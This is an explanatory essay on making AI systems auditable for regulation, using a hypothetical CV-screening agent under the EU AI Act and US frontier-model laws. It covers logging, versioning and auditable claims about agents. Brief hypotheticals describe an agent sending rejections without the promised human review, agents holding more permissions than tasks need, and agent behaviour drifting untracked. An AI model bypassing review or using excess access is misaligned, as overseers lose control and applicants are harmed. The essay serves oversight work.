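# Making AI systems specific and auditable enough to regulate

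## What an audit of an AI system needs

An audit is an independent check of a system or an organisation against a stated standard, in which the auditor uses evidence to reach a verdict. Auditors have long checked companies' accounts, and audits are also common in health care, education and public policy. AI auditing is much younger. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how it still lacks the settled tools, metrics and expertise that financial auditors rely on. In one of the best-known AI audits, journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found bias against defendants of colour. Companies also audit their own systems, which helps developers find faults before release. But outsiders put little trust in these internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the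 results.

In *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* (*Communications of the ACM*), Shen and colleagues write, "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." They do not test this assumption. Their article examines which items on two public-sector purchasing checklists experts can verify today, but does not compare rules that people can check with rules that they cannot. One could object that a rule might deter companies through the threat of lawsuits after a harm, even if nobody could check compliance beforehand. Some firms might obey an unchecked rule out of conscience or to protect their reputation. A regulator might also protect people by banning or restricting a system it cannot inspect. And some critics suspect that audits mostly produce good paperwork.

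### An example: screening job applicants

A hypothetical employer receives 2,000 job applications a day and screens them with a vendor's tool built on another company's language model. The tool scores each CV. An agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, then emails a rejection to every applicant whose score is too low. The model is only the trained network, while the system also includes the prompts, data sources, filters, interface and tools the model can use, such as the employer's email account.

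So three companies are involved in each rejection. In EU law the vendor is the provider, the party that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the employer is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority. The vendor also states what the tool is for, which EU law calls its intended purpose. This statement determines much of what an assessor tests the tool against. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, the category that carries the heaviest duties short of a ban.

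An audit can easily fail at the company behind the language model, even though that company is further from the applicant, because the vendor may know little about how that company trained the model or when it last changed it. EU law will require the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply, according to the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

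### The four elements

Whoever audits the employer's system needs four things:

1. A standard, meaning a requirement that the system must meet, such as a ban on rejecting applicants because of their sex.
2. An object, meaning a particular system in a particular version, over a particular period.
3. Evidence, meaning records and test results from which an outsider can work out what the system did.
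4. A rule for reaching a verdict, which settles what result counts as a pass and what counts as a failure.

Suppose first that there is no standard, and the employer promises only that its screening is fair. 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for driving jobs. Of these, 400 men and 200 women hold the required licence, and the tool passes exactly those 600 people. The tool did perfectly if fairness means that equally qualified applicants fare equally well, but badly if it means that men and women pass at similar rates, since 40 per cent of the men passed and only 20 per cent of the women. Even with complete data, the auditor cannot say whether the employer kept its promise. Shen and colleagues point out a similar problem in criminal justice, where the definitions and metrics for crime can be ambiguous and the data may not capture what judges are trying to achieve.

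An auditor can also adopt a standard by accident. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for auditing AI systems continuously, cites a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular fairness tools apply the American four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The women in the example pass at half the men's rate, so such a tool would report a problem. That result is meaningful in the United States, but in a country whose law contains no such rule, the auditor has measured the system against a requirement that nobody there imposed.

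An audit's object becomes unclear when the auditor examines one part of a system and people take the verdict to cover all of it. Suppose an auditor runs 500 test CVs through a vendor's scoring tool and finds nothing wrong. The tool cannot open certain files, however, and leaves their scores blank. The employer's agent treats a blank as a zero and sends a rejection. The auditor's verdict on the scoring tool is correct, but it doesn't help the applicants whose CVs were never read. For this sort of reason, Waltersdorfer and colleagues count the people and the organisation around the software as part of the AI system.

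One of their own projects, a cloud platform where small health-app companies store their users' data and researchers analyse it, illustrates the problem of missing evidence. Each user's consent limits what the researchers may do. One audit question was whether the platform had run its consent check when it collected the data for a study. To answer it, the auditor needs a record of the check and its result. If the platform had kept no such record, inspecting the software afterwards would not have helped, because the code can show that a consent check exists but not that it ran on the day in question. The auditor would then have to report that nobody can tell whether the check ran, which a careless reader may mistake for a pass. Gaps like this seem to be common. Verma and colleagues report that developers working on several projects at once often regard documentation as slow and optional, and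 they list poor logging among the main organisational obstacles to AI audits.

Even with a standard, an object and plenty of evidence, an audit can fail if it has no rule for deciding whether the system passes. Shen and colleagues imagine a set of labelled traffic images for training a self-driving car, with a score for how often the labellers disagreed. The score is easy to compute, but nobody knows what a given score implies for the car's safety, so nobody can say which score is too high. The recruitment tool raises the same difficulty. Suppose an auditor swaps a man's name for a woman's on otherwise identical CVs and the score drops by two points out of 100. Without a threshold, the auditor can't say whether the tool has failed, and an employer that picks the threshold after seeing the result can choose one that lets the tool pass. The remedy is an auditable claim, which fixes the version,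 the period, the records and the decision rule in advance.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues do not include a verdict rule. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete audit questions, and their four elements are the auditor, the system, the questions and the material. The questions serve roughly as a standard, but answering them does not settle whether the system passes. In another of their projects, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, and one audit question concerned the software's average confidence in each type of fact over time. A figure of, say, 0.82 would help the people who run the software track changes, but a regulator would also need to know what figure the agency had to reach.

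### Auditability, transparency and explainability

A system is auditable if it and its records let an independent party reach a verdict. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. A system is transparent if information about its design, data and use is available, and explainable if people can understand how it makes decisions.

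A transparent system may be impossible to audit. The vendor of a CV-scoring tool could publish all of the tool's code and a full description of its data, yet keep no record of which version scored the applications that arrived in March. No one could then establish whether the March rejections were lawful. A system can also be auditable even if no one can explain it. Even the company that trained the language model may be unable to say why one CV scored 61 and another 64. But an auditor who has the score, outcome and sex of every applicant in March can compare the pass rates of men and women, and judge whether the tool meets any requirement that concerns those rates. Verma and colleagues hold that a system does not have to be inherently transparent or explainable to be auditable, though they add that both qualities make an audit easier.

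How much an explanation matters depends on the requirement. According to the European Commission, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, and this can make it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in hiring. This seems right for a single applicant with a complaint, who cannot learn from pass rates for the whole of March whether she was denied an interview because of her sex. An auditor can still run her CV through the same version of the system with only the name changed, and compare the scores. The test doesn't require knowing how the model works, but the vendor must have kept the version and the employer must have kept the CV.

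Sometimes an explanation is the wrong remedy. Shen and colleagues describe a person who doubts the result of a COVID test that works by analysing the voice. Explaining the relevant features of the voice would help this person little, and an ordinary COVID test would be more useful. Similarly, a rejected job applicant might benefit more if a recruiter read their CV than if they received a list of the phrases that lowered its score.

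Transparency also has drawbacks that auditability can avoid. Shen and colleagues warn that published information may expose private data or help people to game a system. If applicants knew which phrases the tool rewarded, they would soon all use them. The vendor could instead publish nothing and open its records to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The system would then be auditable without being transparent, and the public would have to trust the auditor.

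### Documentation and logs

Audit evidence comes largely from two kinds of record, documentation and logs. People write documentation to describe how they built and tested a system and how they meant others to use it. A log is a record of events that the system writes automatically while it runs. Waltersdorfer and colleagues make much the same distinction between static and dynamic artefacts. The EU's AI Act also separates them, with one article on technical documentation and another on logs. Under the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a provider's documentation must demonstrate compliance and give the authorities what they need to assess the system themselves.

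An auditor needs documentation of what was supposed to happen and a log of what did happen. Many findings come from comparing them. Suppose the employer's documents state that a recruiter reviews every rejection before it goes out, but the agent's log records 1,400 rejections sent between 2:00 and 2:20 on a Sunday morning. That is 70 a minute, faster than a recruiter could review them. An auditor with only the documents would have credited the employer with human review, and the log alone would not have shown that the employer had promised any. Because the audited system produced the log, a careful auditor would also ask for an independent record, such as the mail server's list of messages sent.

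Waltersdorfer and colleagues suggest starting from the audit questions and collecting the records needed to answer them. They argue that tracking everything is seldom feasible and raises problems of privacy and data management. For the permit software, the records needed were version numbers, timestamps, whether each run had finished, confidence values and users' corrections. The researchers reached their list of questions only after several rounds of revision, so a team that waits for the auditor to arrive before deciding what to record will probably find that it kept the wrong records.

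### The laws and their dates

The EU regulates AI systems largely by their use, so its law applies to both the vendor and the employer. Three American states have passed laws that apply to the companies that develop the largest models, regardless of how customers use those models.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates depend on which annex of the act covers a system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) cites employment, education and access to essential services as examples. Annex I lists EU product safety laws and covers AI used as a safety component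 of products such as medical devices.

The state laws apply to frontier models, which the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In New York, California and Illinois, most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to the RAISE Act, the California Legislature's bill analysis (2025) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The laws' starting dates come from Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

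| Law | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers of the systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products under Annex I | Providers and deployers of the systems | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 for most provisions |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
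| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The state laws would not cover the employer or the vendor in the example, since neither trained a frontier model. They might well cover the company that supplies the language model. Illinois will require such a company, if it is large enough, to hire an independent auditor every year (DLA Piper, 2026). How long the state laws will remain in force is uncertain. Federal efforts to override state AI laws have continued since December 2025, and the privacy group EPIC has contested each of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

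Under the amended EU act, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private employer whose vendor launched the tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the high-risk duties applying, as long as the vendor did not significantly change its design. Replacing the underlying language model might end this exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

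## Deciding what counts as the system and when it has changed

An auditor has to decide which parts belong to the system before testing it, because the verdict covers only those parts. If the boundary around a hiring system is too narrow, the audit can miss the cause of a rejection, such as a CV that the scoring tool could not open. If the boundary is too wide, the audit has no clear end, because the system also depends on a mail server, a cloud company and the state of the labour market.

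One workable method is to start from a single outcome, here a rejection email, and trace back to every part that could have changed it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar to companies that sell agents. It treats a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic compliance task.

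### How each part can change the outcome

Suppose an auditor tests only the language model. She sends it 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name, asks for scores and finds no difference between men and women. The model has passed, but at least five other parts of the employer's system could still produce unfair rejections:

- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the vendor sends to the model along with each CV. If it tells the model to mark down gaps in employment, applicants who took parental leave lose points. The auditor used a prompt of her own, so her test missed this.
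- Retrieval is the step in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. If the tool fetches the CVs of previously successful drivers as examples, and nearly all of them were men, the model may favour applicants who resemble them.
- Tools let the agent act and search outside the model. An agent with web search could find an applicant's age or photograph, which the CV left out.
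- Filters block certain inputs and outputs. A filter against sexual content might block the CV of someone who worked at a sexual health clinic, and the tool would then return no score.
- The human reviewer can override the score. If a recruiter reinstates 30 rejected men and 5 rejected women each week, the outcome may be unequal even though the scores were not.

Changing a system's settings may also change its risks, even when the code and training data stay the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a personnel department that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on a configuration screen the vendor provides.

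Auditors sometimes mistake the model for the system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) mention a team that claimed to audit systems for classifying melanomas but measured only the models' sensitivity and similar figures. They also cite a 2025 count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3 per cent the full system.

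A boundary around one whole system can still be too narrow. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from several vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor then recalibrates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system is unchanged, but the risk classes it receives no longer mean what they did when its vendor validated it, so its alarms may become less reliable. Separate audits of the two systems could easily miss this. The hospital is probably best placed to test them together, because it connected them.

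An auditor should also state what the boundary leaves out. The auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, examined one product and wrote that it was just as important to define what they were not auditing. According to Davis and colleagues, they left out other tools because they could not get access to them. The auditors were honest about the audit's limits, but the tools a company is willing to show may not be the ones that matter most to an applicant.

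### Who answers for which part in EU law

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on someone else's general-purpose model, EU law regulates the model and the system separately. In the hiring example, this divides the duties among three companies, roughly as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The heaviest duty is the vendor's conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements.

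| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Language model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for the authorities and give a shorter version to companies that build on it |
| Vendor | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, document the system, enable logging and human oversight, test accuracy, carry out the conformity assessment |
| Employer | Deployer | Keep the system under human oversight, tell applicants about its role, explain decisions on request |

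The vendor has to prove that the whole tool complies, but Punzi and colleagues point out that it is entitled only to high-level information about the model, while the authorities can obtain details of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. The written agreement between the vendor and the model's supplier should fill this gap. However, the vendor typically has much less bargaining power than the supplier, and the EU's AI Office has not yet published the voluntary template contract terms that the act encourages it to recommend.

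According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), another company can take on the provider's duties in three ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that builds its own CV screener on a general chat system therefore becomes a provider. Schnurr finds it less clear whether an employer becomes one if its recruiters merely ask a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

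The chat system's original provider must then help the new provider comply. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr adds that the duty to sign a written agreement has no such exception, so it is uncertain how much help a supplier can refuse.

When a company modifies the model itself, the Commission presumes that the company has become the model's provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training, according to the law firm Freshfields. A vendor that further trains a large model on a few thousand CVs would use far less than that.

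Critics object that such rules treat a chain of services as if it were one system under one company's control. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that responsibility is spread across many companies, each of which can see little of the chain beyond its own contractual partners. They call this limit the accountability horizon. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that developers know how their model tends to fail but not how people will use it, while users may know nothing of those failures. If the law puts the whole burden on one of them, that party becomes liable for things it can neither know nor control.

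The AI Act does not go that far, since all three companies have duties. But only the vendor has to vouch for the entire tool, and it rents the most important part from another company. It is fair to hold the vendor responsible for its choice of supplier only if some suppliers answer questions, and a small vendor may not find one that does. *Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and holds that the separation between provider and deployer collapses in agents made of several components. That seems too strong for the hiring tool, where the two companies are easy to tell apart. The problem there is that neither the vendor nor the employer can find out enough about the model. An auditor hired by the employer will probably have the same problem, because the employer can open its own records and perhaps the vendor's, but not those of a supplier with which it has no contract.

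### What existing standards and audits cover

Official guidance on documentation does not yet cover whole systems. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft standard, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), with templates only for datasets and models. The draft defines a model as the architecture and the trained parameters, which excludes even the filters that companies usually ship with a model. NIST left out whole systems because it considers documentation practices for them "less mature". It also says it found no principled basis for including some surrounding components and not others, and asks reviewers to suggest one.

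The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had criticised this exclusion when NIST published an earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist. It asked NIST at least to name the subject as future work, which the July draft does. NIST's caution is understandable, since a premature template could entrench bad practices, but a vendor that filled in the model template perfectly would have documented none of the five parts listed above.

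Audits of whole systems are also at an early stage. Davis and colleagues reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how components, systems and people work together. In November 2024 they searched six databases for documents on AI auditing in general, because hardly anyone uses the term "system integration". They screened 4,259 documents, including 77 from their own collection, and 58 met their criteria. Seven of the 58 concerned hiring.

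About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed or outlined an audit method rather than applying an existing one. They assessed 33 qualities in total, most often technical performance. Only three were specific to integration: compatibility (whether the connections between parts work), completeness (whether a process has all the pieces it needs) and oversight (whether someone has clear authority over the result). Each of these appeared in six documents or fewer. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and nearly three quarters of the audits were internal. Where one company's model fed another company's system, the two companies rarely worked together to trace the whole chain.

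Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where outside auditors check every aircraft's integration against a common standard, and conclude that most of the AI work resembles evaluation more than auditing. The comparison is fair, but the search is two years old and favoured academic publications, so it would have missed private audits by consultancies and anything companies have since developed for agents.

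### Knowing that something has changed

A verdict applies to a particular version of a system, so everyone who relies on the verdict needs to know when that version has been replaced. Missing a change can be dangerous. Analyses cited by Davis and colleagues name an inadequately reviewed update to the control software as one cause of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

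A version identifier refers to exactly one state of a component. The vendor may call its tool version 4.2, but this number covers only what the vendor controls. A full identifier for the employer's system would list the model, the system prompt, the document collection, the filters, the agent's permissions, the cut-off score and the recruiters' instructions, each with its own version or date. A change to any item creates a new version of the system, and the log should record which list applied to each decision.

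The model is the hardest item to specify. Suppliers often sell access under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which refers to the newest. A vendor that uses the general name can end up running a different model without changing its own code. Using the dated name prevents this only until the supplier retires that version, after which nobody can rerun an old CV to investigate a complaint. Access can also end abruptly. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, which lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could appeal only through an online form.

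The vendor can catch silent updates by scoring the same 50 stored CVs every morning. It scores each CV ten times because a language model may give the same CV slightly different scores between runs. Suppose the daily average normally moves by less than one point. If it drops by five points overnight, something has changed, though the test can't show what. In their checklist for recruitment systems, Punzi and colleagues ask providers to identify errors that a third party's system could cause. They suggest evidence of this sort, including version control, monitoring for unusual outputs and a fallback for when the outside model fails.

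### Which changes require a new assessment

EU law requires a new conformity assessment only when a system undergoes a substantial modification. As Schnurr explains, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as new, but the Commission's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, allows the provider to reuse tests and documents for aspects that the modification does not affect.

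Many ordinary changes fall in between. Schnurr imagines a retailer that uses a screening tool for entry-level jobs. The retailer might start using it for all jobs, or retrain it on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. The vendor might replace the tool's underlying language model. Whether that replacement is substantial depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

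The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more formal way to settle the matter beforehand. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, it in effect approves a range of versions, and the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it still detects at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed test set.

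The vendor of the hiring tool could write a similar plan. The plan might allow it to replace the language model only if, on 2,000 stored applications, the pass rates of men and of women each stay within two points of those for the audited version. An auditor could check such a plan, but the safeguard would be weaker than the American one. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body would have to agree that two points was a sensible limit. Schnurr's hospital example shows another weakness of approval in advance. The recalibration fell within a plan that the vendor had declared beforehand, but it could still disturb the alarms on the ward because the plan covered only the vendor's own system.

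### Auditing on fixed dates or after a change

An audit on a fixed date, such as the yearly audit that Illinois will require of large model developers, happens whether or not anyone notices a change or admits to one, but it may come long after the change. If the employer's auditor comes every January and the model changes on 10 March, the new model will handle about 600,000 applications before anyone checks it.

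A triggered audit starts when a specified event occurs, such as a new model or a shift in pass rates. It is faster, but it depends on someone detecting the event, and the company that defines the trigger may define it narrowly. Small changes can also add up without triggering an audit. If the trigger is a fall of more than two points in women's pass rate from one version to the next, eight updates that each lower the rate by one point would take it from 30 per cent to 22 per cent without an audit. Comparing each version with the last audited one would fix this, because the third update would then trigger an audit.

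A trigger tied to updates will miss a system that goes wrong while its components stay the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that the data and the users' behaviour can shift after release. For instance, the employer might start advertising in another country and receive CVs in a format that the tool reads badly. The paper proposes continuous monitoring to estimate the risk that the system is violating a stated requirement. Some agents also change their behaviour as they accumulate memory and feedback, even though nobody has released a new version. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

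Schnurr would exempt routine updates from the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether small updates have together amounted to a substantial one. The paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from lenient treatment of routine updates. But the periodic check would burden such companies, and it addresses a real gap. For the hiring tool, a sensible arrangement would combine a yearly audit, a retest after any change to the listed components, and monitoring of pass rates in between.

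### A new language model in March

Suppose the vendor launches its tool in mid-December 2027, just after the high-risk duties begin, and an auditor passes the employer's system in January. The tool requests the language model by its general name. On 10 March 2028 the supplier assigns that name to a new model, and nothing else changes.

The January findings remain true of the version the auditor examined. A finding no longer applies to decisions after 10 March if the new model could have changed the result.

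| January finding | After 10 March | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Equally qualified men and women passed at similar rates | Lapses | Vendor retests on stored applications; employer supplies recent outcomes |
| Changing the first name did not change the score | Lapses | Vendor reruns the test |
| A cut-off of 60 let suitable applicants through | Lapses | Vendor compares old and new scores; employer resets the cut-off |
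| The tool could read all common file types | Survives if separate software reads the files; lapses if the model does | Vendor confirms which |
| The agent could email only applicants | Survives if the mail server enforces the limit; lapses if only the prompt does | Vendor and employer check |
| A recruiter reviewed every rejection | Survives as to the procedure, but the recruiter may not recognise the new model's mistakes | Employer samples recent reviews |
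| The system logged every score and email | Survives if the log shows the new model's version | Vendor checks |

The cut-off is easy to overlook. If the new model is no less fair but scores everyone three points lower, every applicant who would have scored 60, 61 or 62 is now rejected. The row on email shows why Nannini and colleagues want companies to restrict an agent's permissions outside the language model. A limit in the mail server does not depend on how well a new model follows instructions.

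The supplier knows about the change first, but it may have no clear duty to warn the vendor. According to Schnurr, the AI Act largely doesn't specify how companies in the chain should notify each other of modifications, so the contract matters a great deal. The vendor then has to decide whether the replacement is a substantial modification. If it planned for a new model in its original assessment and the retest results stay within the planned limits, it can update its documentation and continue. If not, it probably needs a new conformity assessment, in which it can reuse the earlier findings that still hold.

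It is less clear who made the modification, since the vendor itself did nothing. Read literally, the rule about third parties might even make the supplier the provider of the hiring tool, which would be odd because the supplier may not know the tool exists. If the vendor had launched the tool in November 2027, it would have another reason to call the change minor, since a significant design change would end the tool's exemption from the high-risk duties.

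The employer has modified nothing and remains a deployer, but it can limit the harm soonest by turning off automatic rejections until the retests are done. A week of retesting would leave its recruiters with 14,000 applications to review, so it may prefer the vendor to return to the old model, if the supplier still offers it. If the system fails the retests, the employer should find everyone the system has rejected since 10 March and have their applications scored again. This is possible only if it kept the CVs.

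## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be checked

The EU AI Act requires the vendor of the hiring tool to give it an "appropriate level of accuracy" (European Commission, *Article 15*), but it gives no figure. The level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). Before an auditor can test the tool, somebody has to decide what it is for, which mistakes count and how many are too many.

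### From "appropriate" to a number

Suppose the vendor runs the tool on 400 stored applications for driving jobs. Two recruiters have already read them all and agreed that 175 applicants are qualified. The employer can interview 105 people, and the tool shortlists 95 qualified applicants and 10 unqualified ones. Is the tool accurate enough?

The vendor has to start with the intended purpose, because the act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, and counts sales material as evidence of it, along with the instructions and technical documentation. An auditor can't measure a brochure's promise to "find the best talent". A usable statement would be that the tool shortlists applicants for driving jobs, from CVs in German or English, by comparing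 each CV with the requirements in the advertisement, and that a recruiter makes the final decision.

*Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, also requires the vendor to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that people are likely to try anyway. An employer might use the tool for office jobs, or let an agent reject applicants without a recruiter's involvement. The vendor could test the tool on office applications to see how badly it does, or make it refuse them.

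The purpose largely determines the population, meaning the people on whom the vendor tests the tool. If 30 per cent of real applicants write in English but only 2 per cent of the test CVs are in English, the vendor will learn very little about how the tool treats those applicants.

The next step is to choose a metric. The tool made the right decision about 310 of the 400 applicants (it rightly shortlisted 95 and rightly left out 215), so its overall accuracy was 77.5 per cent. Even a tool that rejected everybody would have scored 56 per cent. An employer might care more that 90 per cent of the people on the shortlist were qualified, while applicants might care more that the tool turned away 80 of the 175 qualified people, or 46 per cent.

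Published methods do not necessarily settle the choice. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the act's duties into 11 broad requirements and then into practical checks. Its only check for accuracy and uncertainty is whether the system's confidence matches its results. That check is informative, but a tool could pass it by giving every applicant in the example the same 44 per cent chance of being qualified, since about 44 per cent of them are, even though it would be useless for choosing between them.

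The vendor then needs a threshold. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but does not set the numbers. With 105 interview places and 175 qualified applicants, even a perfect tool would have turned away 40 per cent of the qualified applicants, so turning away 46 per cent is only six percentage points worse than the best possible result. A sensible threshold might be based on the results of the recruiters whose work the tool replaces. If recruiters who fill 105 places by hand usually find 88 qualified applicants, the vendor could require the tool to find at least 88.

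Finally, the decision rule states what each possible result means, including what happens when the tool can't open a file. The complete test might require version 4.2 of the tool, when choosing 105 of these 400 applicants, to shortlist at least 88 of those whom both recruiters judged qualified, with an unreadable CV counted as a rejection. The tool shortlisted 95 of the qualified applicants, so it passes. Someone may still think that 88 is too low, but the disagreement is now about a specific threshold.

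### Auditable claims and their verdicts

That test uses stored applications. Auditors also have to check claims about what a system did in use, and such claims about agents are often too vague to check. Before accountants accept an assurance engagement, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts this question to agents. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records and who writes them, and the decision rule.

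"Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. An auditor who received every log the employer had ever kept would still not know which emails to look at or what would count as unsafe. The employer could make a narrower claim, that a recruiter approved every rejection in March, and fill in the four elements like this:

| Element | Entry for the employer's agent |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Rejection policy, version 3: a recruiter must approve each rejection before the agent sends it |
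| Actions and period | Every rejection email that the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2028 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log; the mail server's list of deliveries; the personnel system's list of approvals, which the agent cannot edit |
| Decision rule | Each email needs an earlier approval that names the same applicant |

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

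- The claim is supported if the auditor has evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
- It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. When the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it has to be complete for the relevant period.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

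So a single unapproved rejection contradicts the employer's claim, while support requires an approval for every one of the tens of thousands of rejections in the month. This is logical but rather blunt, because the verdict is the same for one slip as for 20,000. Accountants deal with this by asking whether an error is material, meaning large enough to matter, a question Zhao deliberately leaves aside. The employer could write a tolerance into the decision rule in advance, such as one unapproved email in a thousand, and the auditor should report the number of exceptions either way.

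The undecidable verdict keeps an auditor from treating missing evidence as a sign of compliance, but it may also give a company that expects a bad result a reason to lose the log. Zhao proposes that the auditor report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. Where the law required the company to keep the log, it seems fair for the company to bear that uncertainty.

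Making a claim auditable usually narrows it. In Zhao's example, a firm's statement that a person approves every external email becomes a claim about emails with attachments in a single month. A company could have the narrow claim rated "supported" and keep advertising the broad one, so an auditor's report should state both.

The public cares about safety, and no number of small claims adds up to it. A developer can try to connect the claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and an auditor can then check the factual claims on which the argument relies. Whether those claims are enough together remains a matter of judgement. Some policies cannot be turned into checkable claims at all. Zhao gives the example of a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information", which an auditor cannot check from the fields in a log because someone has to interpret what the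 agent wrote.

Claims about test scores need the same care. CatchBench, a benchmark that Zhao helped to develop, tests methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their tasks need. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of five rules based on industry guidance scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both misses and false alarms lower the score. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and on two of the six sources it did slightly better than the five rules. Buyers would therefore learn almost nothing if a vendor truthfully advertised the 0.654 alone.

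Zhao has not tested whether auditors who use the method reach correct verdicts, and the email case uses invented records. The definition is still a good filter. An operator needs perhaps an hour to fill in the four elements, and trying to do so quickly exposes a claim that nobody could check.

### The metric decides the verdict

The vendor's 400 applicants were 200 men and 200 women. Here are the same results by sex:

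| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 75 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 54 | 41 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 6 | 4 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 22.5% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 54% | 55% |
| Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 6% | 3% |

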